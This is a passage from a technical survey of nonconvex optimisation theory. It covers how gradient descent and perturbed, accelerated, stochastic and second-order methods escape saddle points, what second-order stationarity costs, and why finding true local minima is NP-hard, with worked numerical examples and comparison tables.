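*Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a function on which gradient descent must pass d saddles in turn. At the first saddle, f curves downward along x₁ and upward along every other coordinate. At the second, it curves downward along x₂ and upward along the rest, and so on. While gradient descent is leaving the first saddle along x₁, it is therefore also pulling x₂ towards zero, but the escape from the second saddle depends on x₂ being nonzero. The longer the first escape takes,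 the closer gradient descent comes to the second saddle, and the longer it stays there. Meanwhile, x₃ shrinks during both escapes.

A simplified version shows how quickly this adds up. The curvatures are 1 and −1 at every saddle, so with eta = 0.1 each step multiplies the escaping coordinate by 1.1 and those yet to escape by 0.9. All coordinates start at 0.1, and the run leaves a saddle when the escaping coordinate reaches 1.

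| Saddle | Offset on arrival | Steps to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.0072 | 52 |
| 3 | 0.00003 | 110 |
| 4 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 231 |

Each delay is about twice the previous one, so the tenth saddle takes about 20,000 steps and the twentieth about 34 million. Escape time is still logarithmic in the offset at every saddle, but the offset shrinks exponentially with the time already spent. By the fourth saddle, the offset is smaller than the 10⁻⁸ in the earlier example, even though the run started at an ordinary distance.

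In the proof, the upward curvature at each saddle is e (about 2.72) times as strong as the downward curvature, so each saddle multiplies the total time by at least e + 1, or about 3.72. In d dimensions, gradient descent has still not reached a minimum after 3.72^(d−1) steps, which is about 136,000 steps for 10 dimensions and 69 billion for 20.

The rest of the construction makes the function meet the usual assumptions. Du and colleagues join the quadratic regions smoothly with polynomial pieces. They then reflect the function in every coordinate, which puts the saddles in the interior and creates 2^d equivalent minima, and extend it to the whole space. The function is bounded, and its bound, L and rho grow at most polynomially with d. If gradient descent starts at a uniformly random point in [−1, 1]^d with step size at most 1/L, then with probability one it stays at least a constant distance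 away from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in d. Gradient descent with small random perturbations needs only polynomially many steps, because each perturbation restores the offset.

This result is compatible with the theorem of Lee and colleagues, because the run eventually leaves every saddle, and with the gradient descent bound, because a point next to a saddle satisfies it. Du and colleagues show that, for a tolerance that shrinks polynomially with d, the run visits no second-order stationary point during the exponentially long period.

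They also ran both methods on the function in 5 and 10 dimensions. The loss curves flatten once at each saddle. With plain gradient descent, each flat stretch was longer than the one before by a roughly constant factor, while with the perturbed version the stretches stayed about the same length.

In the example, the function must curve upward along each escape direction at all the earlier saddles, and the number of saddles on the path must grow with d. The minima also lie outside the cube where the run starts. Du and colleagues expect a similar construction to work with minima inside it, but leave this open. Their theorem shows that smoothness alone cannot guarantee a fast escape for plain gradient descent, but not that network losses contain such chains of saddles.

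### Slow and fast escapes in simple networks

Shamir finds exponential delays in a more natural family, linear networks with a single weight in each layer, where the delay comes from depth and does not need a chain of saddles. The loss depends only on the product of the k weights, for example through (w₁w₂⋯w_k + 1)². The derivative with respect to one weight contains the product of all the others. If the weights are standard Gaussian, each has an average absolute value below 0.8, so the average absolute value of a product of 50 of them is below 0.000015. The gradient is therefore tiny at the start, and Shamir proves that it is also tiny everywhere within a bounded distance of the starting point. With probability exponentially close to one, gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in k to get within a fixed distance of the minimum loss.

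Shamir's experiments with 25-by-25 weight matrices suggest that wider networks can have the same problem. However, *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2019) proves that randomly initialised gradient descent trains deep linear networks in polynomial time if they are wide enough.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, analysed a case where training escapes a saddle quickly. A network with two ReLU neurons learns to imitate another such network, whose two weight vectors have length one and are at most 90 degrees apart. The inputs are Gaussian, and training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. From a small start, both neurons first turn towards the direction halfway between the two target vectors, which brings them close to a strict saddle. They then separate, and each moves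 to one of the targets. Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow reaches a global minimum from typical starts. For a more structured start, they also prove that the escape time grows only logarithmically with the dimension d. This fits the local calculation, since a random vector typically has about 1/√d of its length along any one direction, and exponential growth offsets that factor in a time of order log d.

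### Non-strict saddles

All the avoidance theorems above require the saddle to have a direction of negative curvature. Without one, a saddle can attract a large share of starting points. Musat and Boumal give the example x³. With a step size of at most 1/3, gradient descent converges to the saddle at 0 from every start between 0 and 1. If the start is uniform between −1 and 1, it converges to the saddle with probability 1/2.

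Non-strict saddles are common in deep linear networks. Wendin and Altafini note that these networks have no local minima apart from global ones, but have infinitely many saddles, both strict and non-strict. They warn that training may slow down so much near a non-strict saddle that it stops too early.

Even when a run escapes a non-strict saddle, it takes longer than escaping a strict one. Suppose a network has k layers with one weight each, all weights start at the same small positive value s, and the squared loss is smallest when their product is 1. Near zero, gradient flow increases each weight w at a rate of about w^(k−1). With two layers, the origin is a strict saddle and the weights grow exponentially, so they reach order 1 in time log(1/s). With three or more layers, the origin is a non-strict saddle and the time is about s^(−(k−2))/(k−2). For s = 0.01, this gives about 4.6 units of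 time with two layers, 100 with three and 5,000 with four.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove the same scaling for networks with smooth activation functions, assuming a linear correlation between inputs and targets. Here k counts only the layers that start small, so a deep network with two such layers still escapes in logarithmic time. They describe the delay as "invisible to standard convergence statements".

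Some non-strict saddles repel almost every path. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2026), in *Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up*, give a test based on the lowest-order terms of f that are not constant near the saddle. The test treats these terms as a polynomial P on the sphere of directions around the saddle. Under gradient flow, a path close to the saddle moves away if P is negative in its current direction and moves closer if P is positive. Its direction also drifts towards lower values of P. A path can therefore converge to the saddle only if its direction settles at a stationary point of P on the sphere where P is zero or positive. If P has negative curvature along the sphere at every such point, the directions that lead into the saddle are unstable, and the saddle is called "weakly strict".

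Their worked example is ½(xyz − 1)², the loss of a linear network with three weights. Near the origin it is approximately ½ − xyz, so P = −xyz and the Hessian is zero. On the sphere, P has 14 stationary points:

- four minima, where the path escapes
- four maxima, where P is positive
- six points on the coordinate axes, where P is zero and bends downward in some direction along the sphere.

The origin is therefore weakly strict. If x, y and z start at the same negative value, gradient flow converges to the origin, but almost any small difference between them eventually turns the path away. The function x³ fails the test because in one dimension a path heading for the saddle cannot turn aside.

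Achour and colleagues prove that the set of starting points from which gradient flow converges to weakly strict saddles has zero volume if the stationary points of P on each sphere are isolated. For linear networks of any depth, they show that the origin is weakly strict whenever it is a saddle and the matrix XYᵀ is nonzero, where X holds the inputs and Y the targets. The same is true of certain other saddles at which some weight matrices are zero.

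However, this does not yet prove avoidance for most linear networks. If a hidden layer has two or more units, rotating them changes the weights on both sides of the layer but not the output. The stationary points of P at the origin then form continuous families, so the isolation condition fails. Achour and colleagues conjecture that avoidance holds without this condition. Their theorems also concern gradient flow, not gradient descent with a finite step size, and they do not bound the escape time.

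## What does a guarantee of avoiding saddle points cost?

Plain gradient descent can take exponentially many steps to get past strict saddles, but adding a little randomness prevents this. If the loss is L-smooth and Hessian-Lipschitz, randomised gradient methods reach a second-order stationary point in as many steps as it takes to reach an epsilon-stationary point, up to factors of log d, where d is the number of parameters. Together, these factors can be large for a large network.

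In 2015, Ge, Huang, Jin and Yuan proved that gradient descent with noise added at every step escapes all strict saddles in polynomially many steps. According to Jin and colleagues, the bound on the number of steps grows at least as fast as d⁴, where d is the number of parameters. For a million parameters, d⁴ is 10²⁴. Levy reduced this factor to d³ in 2016 by normalising the gradient steps, and Jin and colleagues reduced it to log⁴ d a year later.

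### Perturbed gradient descent

The algorithm of Jin and colleagues runs ordinary gradient descent, with a step size of order 1/L, until the gradient norm falls below a threshold more than a hundred times smaller than epsilon. It then does the following:

1. It saves the current point and jumps to a random point in a ball around it, whose radius is at most of order epsilon/L.
2. It takes a fixed number of ordinary gradient steps, about L/sqrt(rho·epsilon) times a logarithm.
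3. It compares the loss with the loss at the saved point. If the loss has fallen by about sqrt(epsilon³/rho), divided by some logarithms, the run goes on. Otherwise the algorithm stops and returns the saved point.

The comparison tests for negative curvature. If the saved point had curvature below −sqrt(rho·epsilon), the jump would almost certainly have led to a larger fall, so a failed escape is good evidence that the point is second-order stationary.

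The curvature tolerance determines both how far the loss falls and how quickly the iterates escape a saddle point. Curvature of −sqrt(rho·epsilon) persists for a distance of about sqrt(epsilon/rho), which is enough to lower the loss by roughly sqrt(epsilon³/rho)/2. With step size 1/L, the offset along the escape direction takes about L/sqrt(rho·epsilon) steps to grow by a factor of e. For L = rho = 10 and epsilon = 0.01, this growth takes about 32 steps, and the loss falls by an amount on the order of 0.0003.

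At the saddle of x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2, where y = 0, a random jump within a radius of 0.001 typically makes |y| about 0.0004. With eta = 0.1, |y| then grows to 0.01 in about 34 steps.

### Why few starting points stay stuck

Suppose the Hessian is constant and only one direction, e, has negative curvature. Gradient descent then multiplies the offset along e by the same factor at every step, so the points that fail to escape in the allotted time are those whose initial offset is below some threshold. These points form a flat slab through the middle of the ball.

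In high dimensions, even a thin slab can contain much of the ball's volume, because a random point in a ball of radius R is typically offset by only about R/√d along any given direction. With a million parameters, a slab one thousandth as thick as the radius contains about 38% of the volume, so the slab must be much thinner than R/√d. Its thickness shrinks exponentially with the number of steps allowed, so increasing that number by a factor of log d is enough.

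When the Hessian varies, the slab bends into what Jin and colleagues call a "thin pancake". A flat slab thick enough to contain it would be too large and would put a power of d back into the bound. They instead measure the pancake's thickness along e, which doesn't require knowing its shape. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, the extended version of their paper, gives a simpler proof of this step.

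A gradient descent run can't travel far without lowering the loss f. If f falls by less than F over t steps of size eta, the squared gradient norms add up to at most 2·F/eta, and the run stays within sqrt(2·eta·t·F) of its start. Suppose two runs have starting points that differ only along the direction e, by more than a tiny width w. If neither run lowers f by F, both stay near the saddle, where the Hessian hardly changes. The gap between them then grows almost as fast as it would with a constant Hessian, and soon becomes too large for both runs to still be near the saddle. At least one of them must therefore have lowered f by F.

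Any two stuck points on a line parallel to e are therefore at most w apart, so the volume of the stuck region is at most w times the largest cross-section of the ball, even if the region bends.

### Counting the steps

Every escape lowers f by about sqrt(epsilon³/rho), so there can be at most about Delta·sqrt(rho)/epsilon^(3/2) of them. Each takes about L/sqrt(rho·epsilon) steps. In the product rho cancels, leaving

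L·Delta/epsilon²

steps. With Delta = 1 the example allows about 3,200 escapes of 32 steps each, or 100,000 steps. A step from a point with a gradient longer than epsilon lowers f by at least epsilon²/(2L), which is the same average progress up to a constant. Escaping saddles and descending slopes therefore draw on the initial gap at about the same rate.

The logarithms come from making failure unlikely. They lengthen each escape by one factor and reduce the guaranteed fall by three, so the full bound of Jin and colleagues is of order

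(L·Delta/epsilon²)·log⁴(d·L·Delta/(epsilon²·delta)),

where delta is the permitted probability of failure.

These logarithmic factors can outweigh everything else in the bound. With the explicit constants in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, a million parameters and 99% reliability, the bound in the example is about 3 × 10¹⁵ steps, compared with 200,000 for an epsilon-stationary point. The constants are loose, so the bound is a poor guide to real runs, but it shows how large a multiplier "up to logarithmic factors" can leave out. The bound still grows slowly with dimension, and a thousand times as many parameters would raise it by only about a quarter.

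The 2017 algorithm needs L, rho and Delta as inputs. The extended version also analyses a simpler method, which adds Gaussian noise at every step and has no stopping test. This method reaches a second-order stationary point at least once within the same order of steps. If it runs twice as long, half of its iterates are second-order stationary points, so an iterate drawn at random has a reasonable chance of being one. As with the first-order bound, this result does not guarantee anything about the last iterate in particular.

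### Searching for negative curvature directly

A random jump followed by gradient descent is an indirect way to find a direction that bends downward. More direct methods use Hessian-vector products. The product Hv of the Hessian and a vector v takes about as much computation as a gradient, because automatic differentiation can compute it without forming H. Two gradients also give an approximation,

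Hv ≈ (∇f(x + r·v) − ∇f(x))/r,

with an error of at most rho·r/2 if v has length one.

Suppose we start with a random vector v and repeatedly replace it with v − Hv/L. Since the eigenvalues of H lie between −L and L, each step multiplies the component along an eigenvector by a number between 0 and 2. The multiplier is largest for the most negative eigenvalue, so the component along that eigenvector eventually dominates. This is the power method, a standard way to find an extreme eigenvector. Near a saddle, gradient descent multiplies its offset from the saddle in almost the same way. *Saving Gradient and Negative Curvature Computations* credits two papers from 2017 with observing that noise injection is essentially a search for negative curvature.

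Zhang and Li (2021), in *Escape saddle points by a simple gradient-descent based algorithm*, use this to remove most of the logarithms. Perturbed gradient descent spends order log d steps on an escape but guarantees a fall of only order 1/log³ d. Zhang and Li spend a similar number of steps finding a direction, and then take one long step along it. If its curvature is at most −sqrt(rho·epsilon)/4, as they guarantee with high probability, a step of length sqrt(epsilon/rho)/2 in the better of the two opposite directions lowers f by at least

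epsilon^(3/2)/(96·sqrt(rho)),

with no logarithm. In the example, this search combined with ordinary gradient descent takes at most about 2 billion gradients for 99% reliability, down from 3 × 10¹⁵. In their experiments, Zhang and Li's method escaped saddles more often than perturbed gradient descent and typically used less than a third as many iterations.

But the theory requires extremely accurate gradients. In the example, a single search with a 1% chance of failure computes about 3,600 gradients at points only 2 × 10⁻⁹ from the saddle. A move that small, spread evenly over a million parameters, changes each one by about 2 × 10⁻¹², which 32-bit arithmetic would round away for most weights. Jin and colleagues warn that gradient differences may be numerically unreliable and that practitioners seldom use them to approximate Hessian-vector products. Zhang and Li rescale their vector at every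 step, which lets them sample gradients farther from the saddle than they otherwise could.

Momentum speeds up the search just as it speeds up descent. With curvature −h, the power method needs about L/h steps, and an accelerated version about sqrt(L/h), again times log d. At h = sqrt(rho·epsilon), multiplying by the number of escapes gives

Delta·L^(1/2)·rho^(1/4)·epsilon^(−7/4),

the same rate as the best first-order methods, provided the descent between saddles is accelerated too. Two groups reached this rate in 2016 with Hessian-vector products and a single factor of log d. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan then reached it by perturbing Nesterov's accelerated method, which uses only gradients but brings in log⁶ d. Zhang and Li's accelerated version needs only gradients and a single log d. Earlier gradient methods with that factor ran one iterative algorithm inside another, which gives users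 more settings to tune.

All these bounds cover the worst case, in which a run meets as many saddles as the initial gap permits. *Saving Gradient and Negative Curvature Computations* presents a method that needs fewer gradients when the run meets fewer saddles. It searches for negative curvature only when the gradient is small, and leaves each such region in a single step. At epsilon = 0.01 and a curvature tolerance of 0.1, ignoring constants, its bound is about 3,200 gradients for descent and up to 6,300 for searches. A run that enters ten regions of small gradient would need only about 63 for searches.

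### Cubic regularisation and the choice of tolerance

Nesterov and Polyak's cubic regularisation needs neither randomness nor logarithms, but it uses the whole Hessian. Recall that a step of length r ends where the gradient norm is at most rho·r² and the smallest eigenvalue at least −1.5·rho·r. With a penalty of rho/6 times the cube of the step length, it also lowers f by at least rho·r³/12. The new point can fail to be second-order stationary only if r exceeds (2/3)·sqrt(epsilon/rho). There can be at most

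41·Delta·sqrt(rho)/epsilon^(3/2)

such steps, or about 130,000 in the example. The curvature condition adds nothing to the order of the bound, because the same steps achieve both conditions. But a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹² entries, and the method needs a new one at every step.

The literature also gives a rate of epsilon^(−3) for this method. Cartis, Gould and Toint (2012), in *Complexity bounds for second-order optimality in unconstrained optimization*, set separate tolerances, epsilon_g for the gradient and epsilon_H for the curvature, and obtain a bound of order

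max(epsilon_g^(−3/2), epsilon_H^(−3)).

The second term arises because a step along a direction of curvature −epsilon_H is guaranteed to lower the objective by only about epsilon_H³/rho². If epsilon_H = sqrt(rho·epsilon), both terms grow as epsilon^(−3/2). If both tolerances equal epsilon, the bound becomes epsilon^(−3). At epsilon = 0.01, ignoring constants, this means a million steps instead of a thousand, but the curvature tolerance tightens from 0.1 to 0.01. Comparing two theorems therefore requires checking how each one sets the curvature tolerance.

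Cartis and colleagues use a function of one variable to show that the epsilon_H^(−3) term reflects the method's actual worst-case behaviour. At the k-th iterate, the gradient is exactly zero and the curvature is −k^(−(1/3+c)), where c is a small positive constant. The method moves a distance of k^(−(1/3+c)) and lowers f by k^(−(1+3c)). These decreases have a finite sum, so f is bounded below. With c = 0.01, the initial gap is about 34, and the curvature rises above −0.01 only after about 670,000 steps. A stopping rule based on the gradient alone would stop at the starting point.

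Trust-region methods instead minimise the quadratic approximation within a limited distance of the current point. *Saving Gradient and Negative Curvature Computations* reports that Cartis and colleagues proved a bound of order max(epsilon_g^(−2)·epsilon_H^(−1), epsilon_H^(−3)) for the standard version. With the linked tolerances, this bound is epsilon^(−5/2), although later variants match the bound for cubic regularisation.

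### Noisy gradients

*On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* extends the perturbation argument to SGD with extra Gaussian noise at every step. It assumes that large errors in the stochastic gradient are exponentially rare, which is stronger than bounded variance. The result depends on whether the gradient computed from each individual sample is Lipschitz:

- If it is, the number of steps grows as epsilon^(−4), as for an epsilon-stationary point, up to logarithms.
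- If it is not, the bound grows as d·epsilon^(−4).

With sigma = 1, the other values as before, and logarithms ignored, the first bound is of order 10⁹ and the second is of order 10¹⁵ for a million parameters.

The factor d comes from a proof that compares two runs with the same random samples and opposite perturbations along the escape direction e. If the sample gradients are Lipschitz, the sampling noise nearly cancels from the difference between the runs while they are close together. Otherwise, the noise in the two runs can differ by about sigma even when they almost coincide, and the perturbation along e has to outweigh this difference. Because e is unknown, the method must add noise of that size in all d directions, with a total variance of d·sigma².

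The logarithmic factors are even larger with stochastic gradients than with exact ones. Zhang and Li give the factor in the Lipschitz case as log¹⁵ d, or about 10¹⁷ for a million parameters. Their search with stochastic gradients reduces it to log² d, or about 190.

In 2018, Daneshmand and colleagues analysed whether sampling noise alone is enough to escape saddle points. They assumed that the noise has variance at least gamma along an escape direction at every saddle, and obtained a bound of gamma^(−4)·epsilon^(−5). *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* points out that gamma in general shrinks like 1/d, so the bound then contains a factor of d⁴.

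In 2019, Fang, Lin and Zhang improved the rate to about epsilon^(−3.5), with a factor of log⁵ d, by averaging the last few iterates of SGD. This doesn't contradict the lower bound of epsilon^(−4) for noisy gradients, because that bound assumes neither a Lipschitz Hessian nor Lipschitz sample gradients.

Variance reduction lowers the rate to epsilon^(−3), again the same as for an epsilon-stationary point. SPIDER achieves this with a separate search for negative curvature and a factor of log² d. Li and Li's variance-reduced method, SSRGD, uses only random perturbations instead of the separate search, and they report rates similar to those for first-order stationarity.

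### What fails without a Lipschitz Hessian

Every bound so far on the cost of second-order stationarity relies on negative curvature persisting for some distance. If the Hessian can change arbitrarily fast, a point may have curvature −1 in a region so small that moving through it barely lowers the objective. The tolerance sqrt(rho·epsilon) is also undefined, because no finite rho bounds how fast the Hessian changes.

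Guan and So (2026) show in *On the hardness of deterministic second-order optimization of functions with Lipschitz gradients* that deterministic methods cannot guarantee even a weaker goal within d − 3 queries, despite access to function values, gradients and Hessians. The goal is to find a point whose gradient is small and which has, for every direction, some point within distance 1/8 where the curvature in that direction is above about −0.009. The bound holds for fixed values of L (about 4.1) and Delta (about 0.07).

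The resisting oracle gives the same reply to every query: value 0, gradient 0, and a Hessian with curvature −1 along one coordinate and zero along all others. Moving along that coordinate only leads to another point like the last one, because the function f dips slightly on either side of each queried point and then returns to its old level. The real descent is along a direction perpendicular to every query. The Hessians at the queried points don't reveal this direction because the construction flattens f along it in tiny regions around those points.

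This oracle would fail if the Hessian were Lipschitz. Curvature of −1 would then persist for a distance of about 1/rho, so a suitable step would lower f by at least 2/(3·rho²). Finitely many such steps would exhaust the initial gap.

The result is stronger for methods that start at the origin and change only coordinates that have appeared in earlier derivatives. These methods can fail no matter how many queries they make. Guan and So include gradient descent, Newton's method and cubic regularisation in this class, under suitable conventions. The theorem doesn't cover randomised methods, and on the function just described, a small random displacement would let gradient descent escape along the hidden direction. The bound for first-order stationarity is unchanged because it doesn't use the Hessian.

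### First-order and second-order costs compared

A second-order stationary point is also an epsilon-stationary point. A lower bound for finding epsilon-stationary points therefore also applies to finding second-order stationary points, as long as the assumptions are the same.

For exact gradients and a Lipschitz Hessian, Zhou's epsilon^(−7/4) lower bound therefore carries over, as does its extension to randomised methods by Zhang, Wu and colleagues. Most gradient methods that avoid saddle points are randomised, so the extension is needed to cover them. Together with the upper bounds above, it shows that the best exponent is the same for finding stationary points and for avoiding saddle points. Whether a factor of log d and some powers of log(1/epsilon) are necessary remains open. Jin and colleagues suspected in 2017 that at least one log d is unavoidable, because their method can also find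 the leading eigenvector of a matrix and the best known algorithms for that problem have the same factor, but they left the proof open.

Randomness matters more for the second-order goal. Consider

f(x) = ½‖x‖² − (v·x)²,

where v is a vector of length one and f bends upward far from the origin, so that it has a lower bound. The origin is a strict saddle with curvature −1 along v. At every point perpendicular to v, though, the value and gradient are the same as for ½‖x‖², whose only stationary point is a minimum. As long as a deterministic method has made fewer than d − 1 queries, a resisting oracle can still choose a v perpendicular to all of them and to the final answer. The method therefore needs about d gradients, whereas a random displacement has a component along v with probability one.

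With noisy gradients, the upper and lower bounds match less completely. The lower bounds from 2019 do not assume a Lipschitz Hessian, so they don't automatically apply here. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* lists the lower bound for second-order points with Lipschitz sample gradients as open.

In every row of the table, f is L-smooth and Hessian-Lipschitz, and the curvature tolerance is sqrt(rho·epsilon) except where stated. The rates omit L, rho, Delta, sigma, constants and powers of log(1/epsilon). The last column gives the ratio between the two rates for a million parameters at epsilon = 0.01.

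| Information and method | epsilon-stationary point | Second-order stationary point | Extra factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact gradients, plain or perturbed gradient descent | epsilon^(−2) | epsilon^(−2)·log⁴ d | 36,000 |
| exact gradients, accelerated methods | epsilon^(−7/4) | epsilon^(−7/4)·log d | 14 |
| exact gradients and Hessians, cubic regularisation | epsilon^(−3/2) | epsilon^(−3/2) | 1 |
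| the same, with curvature tolerance epsilon | epsilon^(−3/2) | epsilon^(−3) | 1,000 |
| noisy gradients, plain or perturbed SGD | epsilon^(−4) | d·epsilon^(−4), times logarithms of d | over 1,000,000 |
| noisy gradients with Lipschitz samples, SGD with or without curvature search | epsilon^(−4) | epsilon^(−4)·log² d | 190 |
| noisy gradients with Lipschitz samples, SGD with averaging | epsilon^(−3.5) | epsilon^(−3.5)·log⁵ d | 500,000 |
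| noisy gradients with Lipschitz samples, variance reduction | epsilon^(−3) | epsilon^(−3)·log² d | 190 |

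## Can a true local minimum be guaranteed?

Unless P = NP, no efficient method can find a local minimum of every smooth function. An efficient method can guarantee one if the loss has an extra property that makes every saddle point easy to detect, but someone has to prove that the loss has this property.

### The strict-saddle property

An exact second-order stationary point is sure to be a local minimum if every stationary point of any other kind is a strict saddle. Algorithms reach only approximate second-order stationary points, so they need a version of this condition with numbers in it. Ge, Huang, Jin and Yuan introduced one in 2015, and Anandkumar and Ge (2016), in *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization*, later generalised it. A function has the strict-saddle property if, for some positive constants g₀, h₀, m and r, every point satisfies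 at least one of these conditions:

- The gradient norm is at least g₀.
- The smallest Hessian eigenvalue is at most −h₀.
- A local minimum lies within distance r, and every Hessian eigenvalue is at least m throughout the ball of radius 2r around that minimum.

Suppose a method returns a second-order stationary point at a tolerance epsilon below both g₀ and h₀²/rho. Its gradient is then too small to meet the first condition, and its curvature is above −h₀. A true local minimum must therefore lie within epsilon/m of the point.

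The function x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2 has the property with g₀ = 0.15, h₀ = 0.5, m = 0.47 and r = 0.15. With rho = 6, any epsilon below about 0.04 is small enough. At epsilon = 0.01, every second-order stationary point lies within about 0.02 of a minimum.

A shallow saddle can still satisfy a fixed tolerance. The function x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/10 has curvature −0.2 at the origin, and its two minima are 0.01 lower. With rho = 6 and epsilon = 0.01, the curvature tolerance is sqrt(0.06), or about 0.245, so the saddle counts as a second-order stationary point. Excluding it requires epsilon below 0.2²/6, or about 0.0067. Excluding a saddle of curvature −h requires epsilon below h²/rho. The bound for perturbed gradient descent grows as epsilon^(−2), and therefore as h^(−4), so dividing h by 10 multiplies the bound by 10,000. If a function has infinitely many strict saddles whose curvatures approach zero,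 no positive tolerance excludes them all.

Anandkumar and Ge list a few problems that have the strict-saddle property, including phase retrieval, which reconstructs a signal from magnitude measurements alone. The condition near minima excludes any loss whose minima form a continuous curve, such as ½(v·ReLU(u) − 1)², because the loss has zero curvature along that curve.

### Why a degenerate Hessian calls for higher derivatives

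A Hessian is degenerate if it has a zero eigenvalue. At a stationary point with a degenerate Hessian, the quadratic term vanishes along the corresponding eigenvector, and the largest remaining term is usually cubic. A cubic term changes sign when the direction is reversed, so unless it is zero, f decreases in one of the two directions. At a local minimum, the third derivative must therefore be zero along every direction of zero curvature.

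The gradient and Hessian of the "monkey saddle" y³ − 3x²y are both zero at the origin, so the origin is a second-order stationary point at every tolerance. It is not a local minimum, because three valleys lead down from it.

If the third derivative vanishes too, the fourth-order terms matter, and lower-order terms can combine with them. Anandkumar and Ge give the example x²y + y². At the origin, the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 2, and the third derivative along the x-axis is zero. The origin is not a local minimum, because the function equals −x⁴/4 on the curve y = −x²/2, where the y² term adds x⁴/4 but the x²y term subtracts x⁴/2. Checking one direction at a time would miss this decrease, because the function does not initially fall along any straight line through the origin.

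Anandkumar and Ge call a stationary point a p-th order local minimum if, within some neighbourhood, moving a distance r lowers f by at most a constant times r^(p+1). A true local minimum meets this definition for every p. The monkey saddle is a second-order local minimum but not a third-order one. The origin of x²y + y² is a third-order local minimum but not a fourth-order one.

The third-order condition is easy to check. One finds all directions of zero curvature, restricts the third derivatives to them, and tests whether the result is zero. Finding a point that satisfies the condition takes more care. An algorithm may approach a bad point through points where the curvature is slightly positive in every direction, and the test gives no information there because there are no directions of zero curvature.

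Anandkumar and Ge therefore search for a "competitive subspace", a set of directions in which the curvature is small compared with the third derivatives. Their algorithm alternates cubic-regularised steps with steps in a random direction from this subspace. If the points with loss no higher than at the start form a bounded set, every limit point of the run satisfies the third-order condition. If every point far from a minimum also has a gradient, negative curvature or third derivatives of at least some fixed size, the algorithm gets close to a true local minimum in polynomially many steps.

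This is a theoretical result. For third derivatives of a given overall size, the guaranteed decrease in the objective per third-order step shrinks as d^(−6), where d is the number of parameters. A network with a million parameters also has 10¹⁸ third derivatives.

### Why the fourth order is hard

Finding a fourth-order local minimum is NP-hard, even for functions with bounded derivatives near the origin and a global minimum within distance 1 of it. The proof starts with a polynomial q whose terms all have degree four. Deciding whether such a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard. Up to scaling, the function to minimise is

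f(x) = q(x) + ‖x‖⁶.

At a stationary point x other than the origin, the slope of f along the ray from the origin through x is zero. At t·x, f equals t⁴·q(x) + t⁶·‖x‖⁶, whose derivative with respect to t at t = 1 is 4·q(x) + 6·‖x‖⁶. Setting this to zero gives q(x) = −1.5·‖x‖⁶, so f(x) = −‖x‖⁶/2, which is negative.

If q is never negative, the origin is therefore the only stationary point. If q is negative somewhere, f falls in proportion to r⁴ along some ray from the origin. The origin is then not a fourth-order local minimum, and every fourth-order local minimum has a negative loss. Finding a fourth-order local minimum thus shows whether q is ever negative.

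Every true local minimum is also a fourth-order local minimum, so finding a true local minimum of these functions is also NP-hard. The functions have no constraints, and a minimum always exists. The first three derivatives are zero at the origin, so a method that relies on them may stop there whether or not the origin is a minimum.

### Recognising a minimum and finding one

The polynomial q also shows that recognising a local minimum is hard, because the origin is a local minimum of q exactly when q is never negative. Murty and Kabadi (1987) had already proved a similar hardness result in *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming*, for quadratic functions xᵀQx where every entry of x must be non-negative. The origin is then a local minimum exactly when xᵀQx is never negative for any such x, which is NP-hard to decide. Replacing each variable by the square of a new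 one removes the non-negativity constraint and turns the quadratic into a polynomial of degree four.

Even if it is hard to test whether a given point is a local minimum, finding a local minimum is not necessarily hard, because another point may be a minimum that is easy to verify. For example, on the region where neither variable is negative, the function 2x₁x₂ − 2x₂² has a local minimum at (1, 0) but not at the origin, where it falls along the x₂-axis. In 1992 Pardalos and Vavasis listed how hard it is to find a local minimum of a quadratic function over a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, among seven open problems in numerical optimisation.

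Ahmadi and Zhang (2020) studied this question in *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer…*. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a local minimum of a quadratic function over a polytope, or even a point within distance cⁿ of one, where n is the number of variables and c is any constant.

Their proof encodes stable sets, which are sets of vertices in a graph with no edges between them. To find out whether a graph with n vertices and adjacency matrix A has a stable set of size s, they minimise

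(s − ½)·(xᵀAx + xᵀx) − (x₁ + … + x_n)²

over points with non-negative entries whose sum is at most some large number S. If the graph has no such stable set, the function increases along every ray from the origin, and the origin is the only local minimum. If it has one, every local minimum lies on the far wall, where the entries add up to S. Writing down an exponentially large S takes only polynomially many digits, so the origin and the wall can be far enough apart for a very rough answer to tell the two cases apart.

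The difficulty depends on the polynomial's degree in an unexpected way. The table summarises *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions* (Ahmadi and Zhang, 2020). In it, "easy" means solvable in polynomial time, and second-order points are exact ones. Semidefinite programs are convex problems over matrices, and efficient methods exist for solving them.

| Task | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 or more |
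|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a stationary or second-order point | easy | easy | easy |
| recognise a local minimum | easy | easy | NP-hard |
| decide whether a stationary point exists | easy | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| decide whether a second-order point exists | easy | semidefinite programs | NP-hard |
| decide whether a local minimum exists | easy | semidefinite programs | NP-hard |

For cubic polynomials, finding a local minimum is easier than finding an arbitrary stationary point. The entries of a cubic's Hessian are linear in x, so the points without negative curvature form a convex set, which semidefinite programs can search. Finding an arbitrary stationary point means solving a system of quadratic equations, and such systems can encode NP-hard problems.

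### Two classes for problems that always have a solution

A smooth function with a lower bound always has approximate stationary points, and it is easy to check whether a point is one. Search problems with these two properties cannot be NP-hard unless NP = coNP, which most researchers consider unlikely. Complexity theorists instead classify them by the argument that proves a solution exists.

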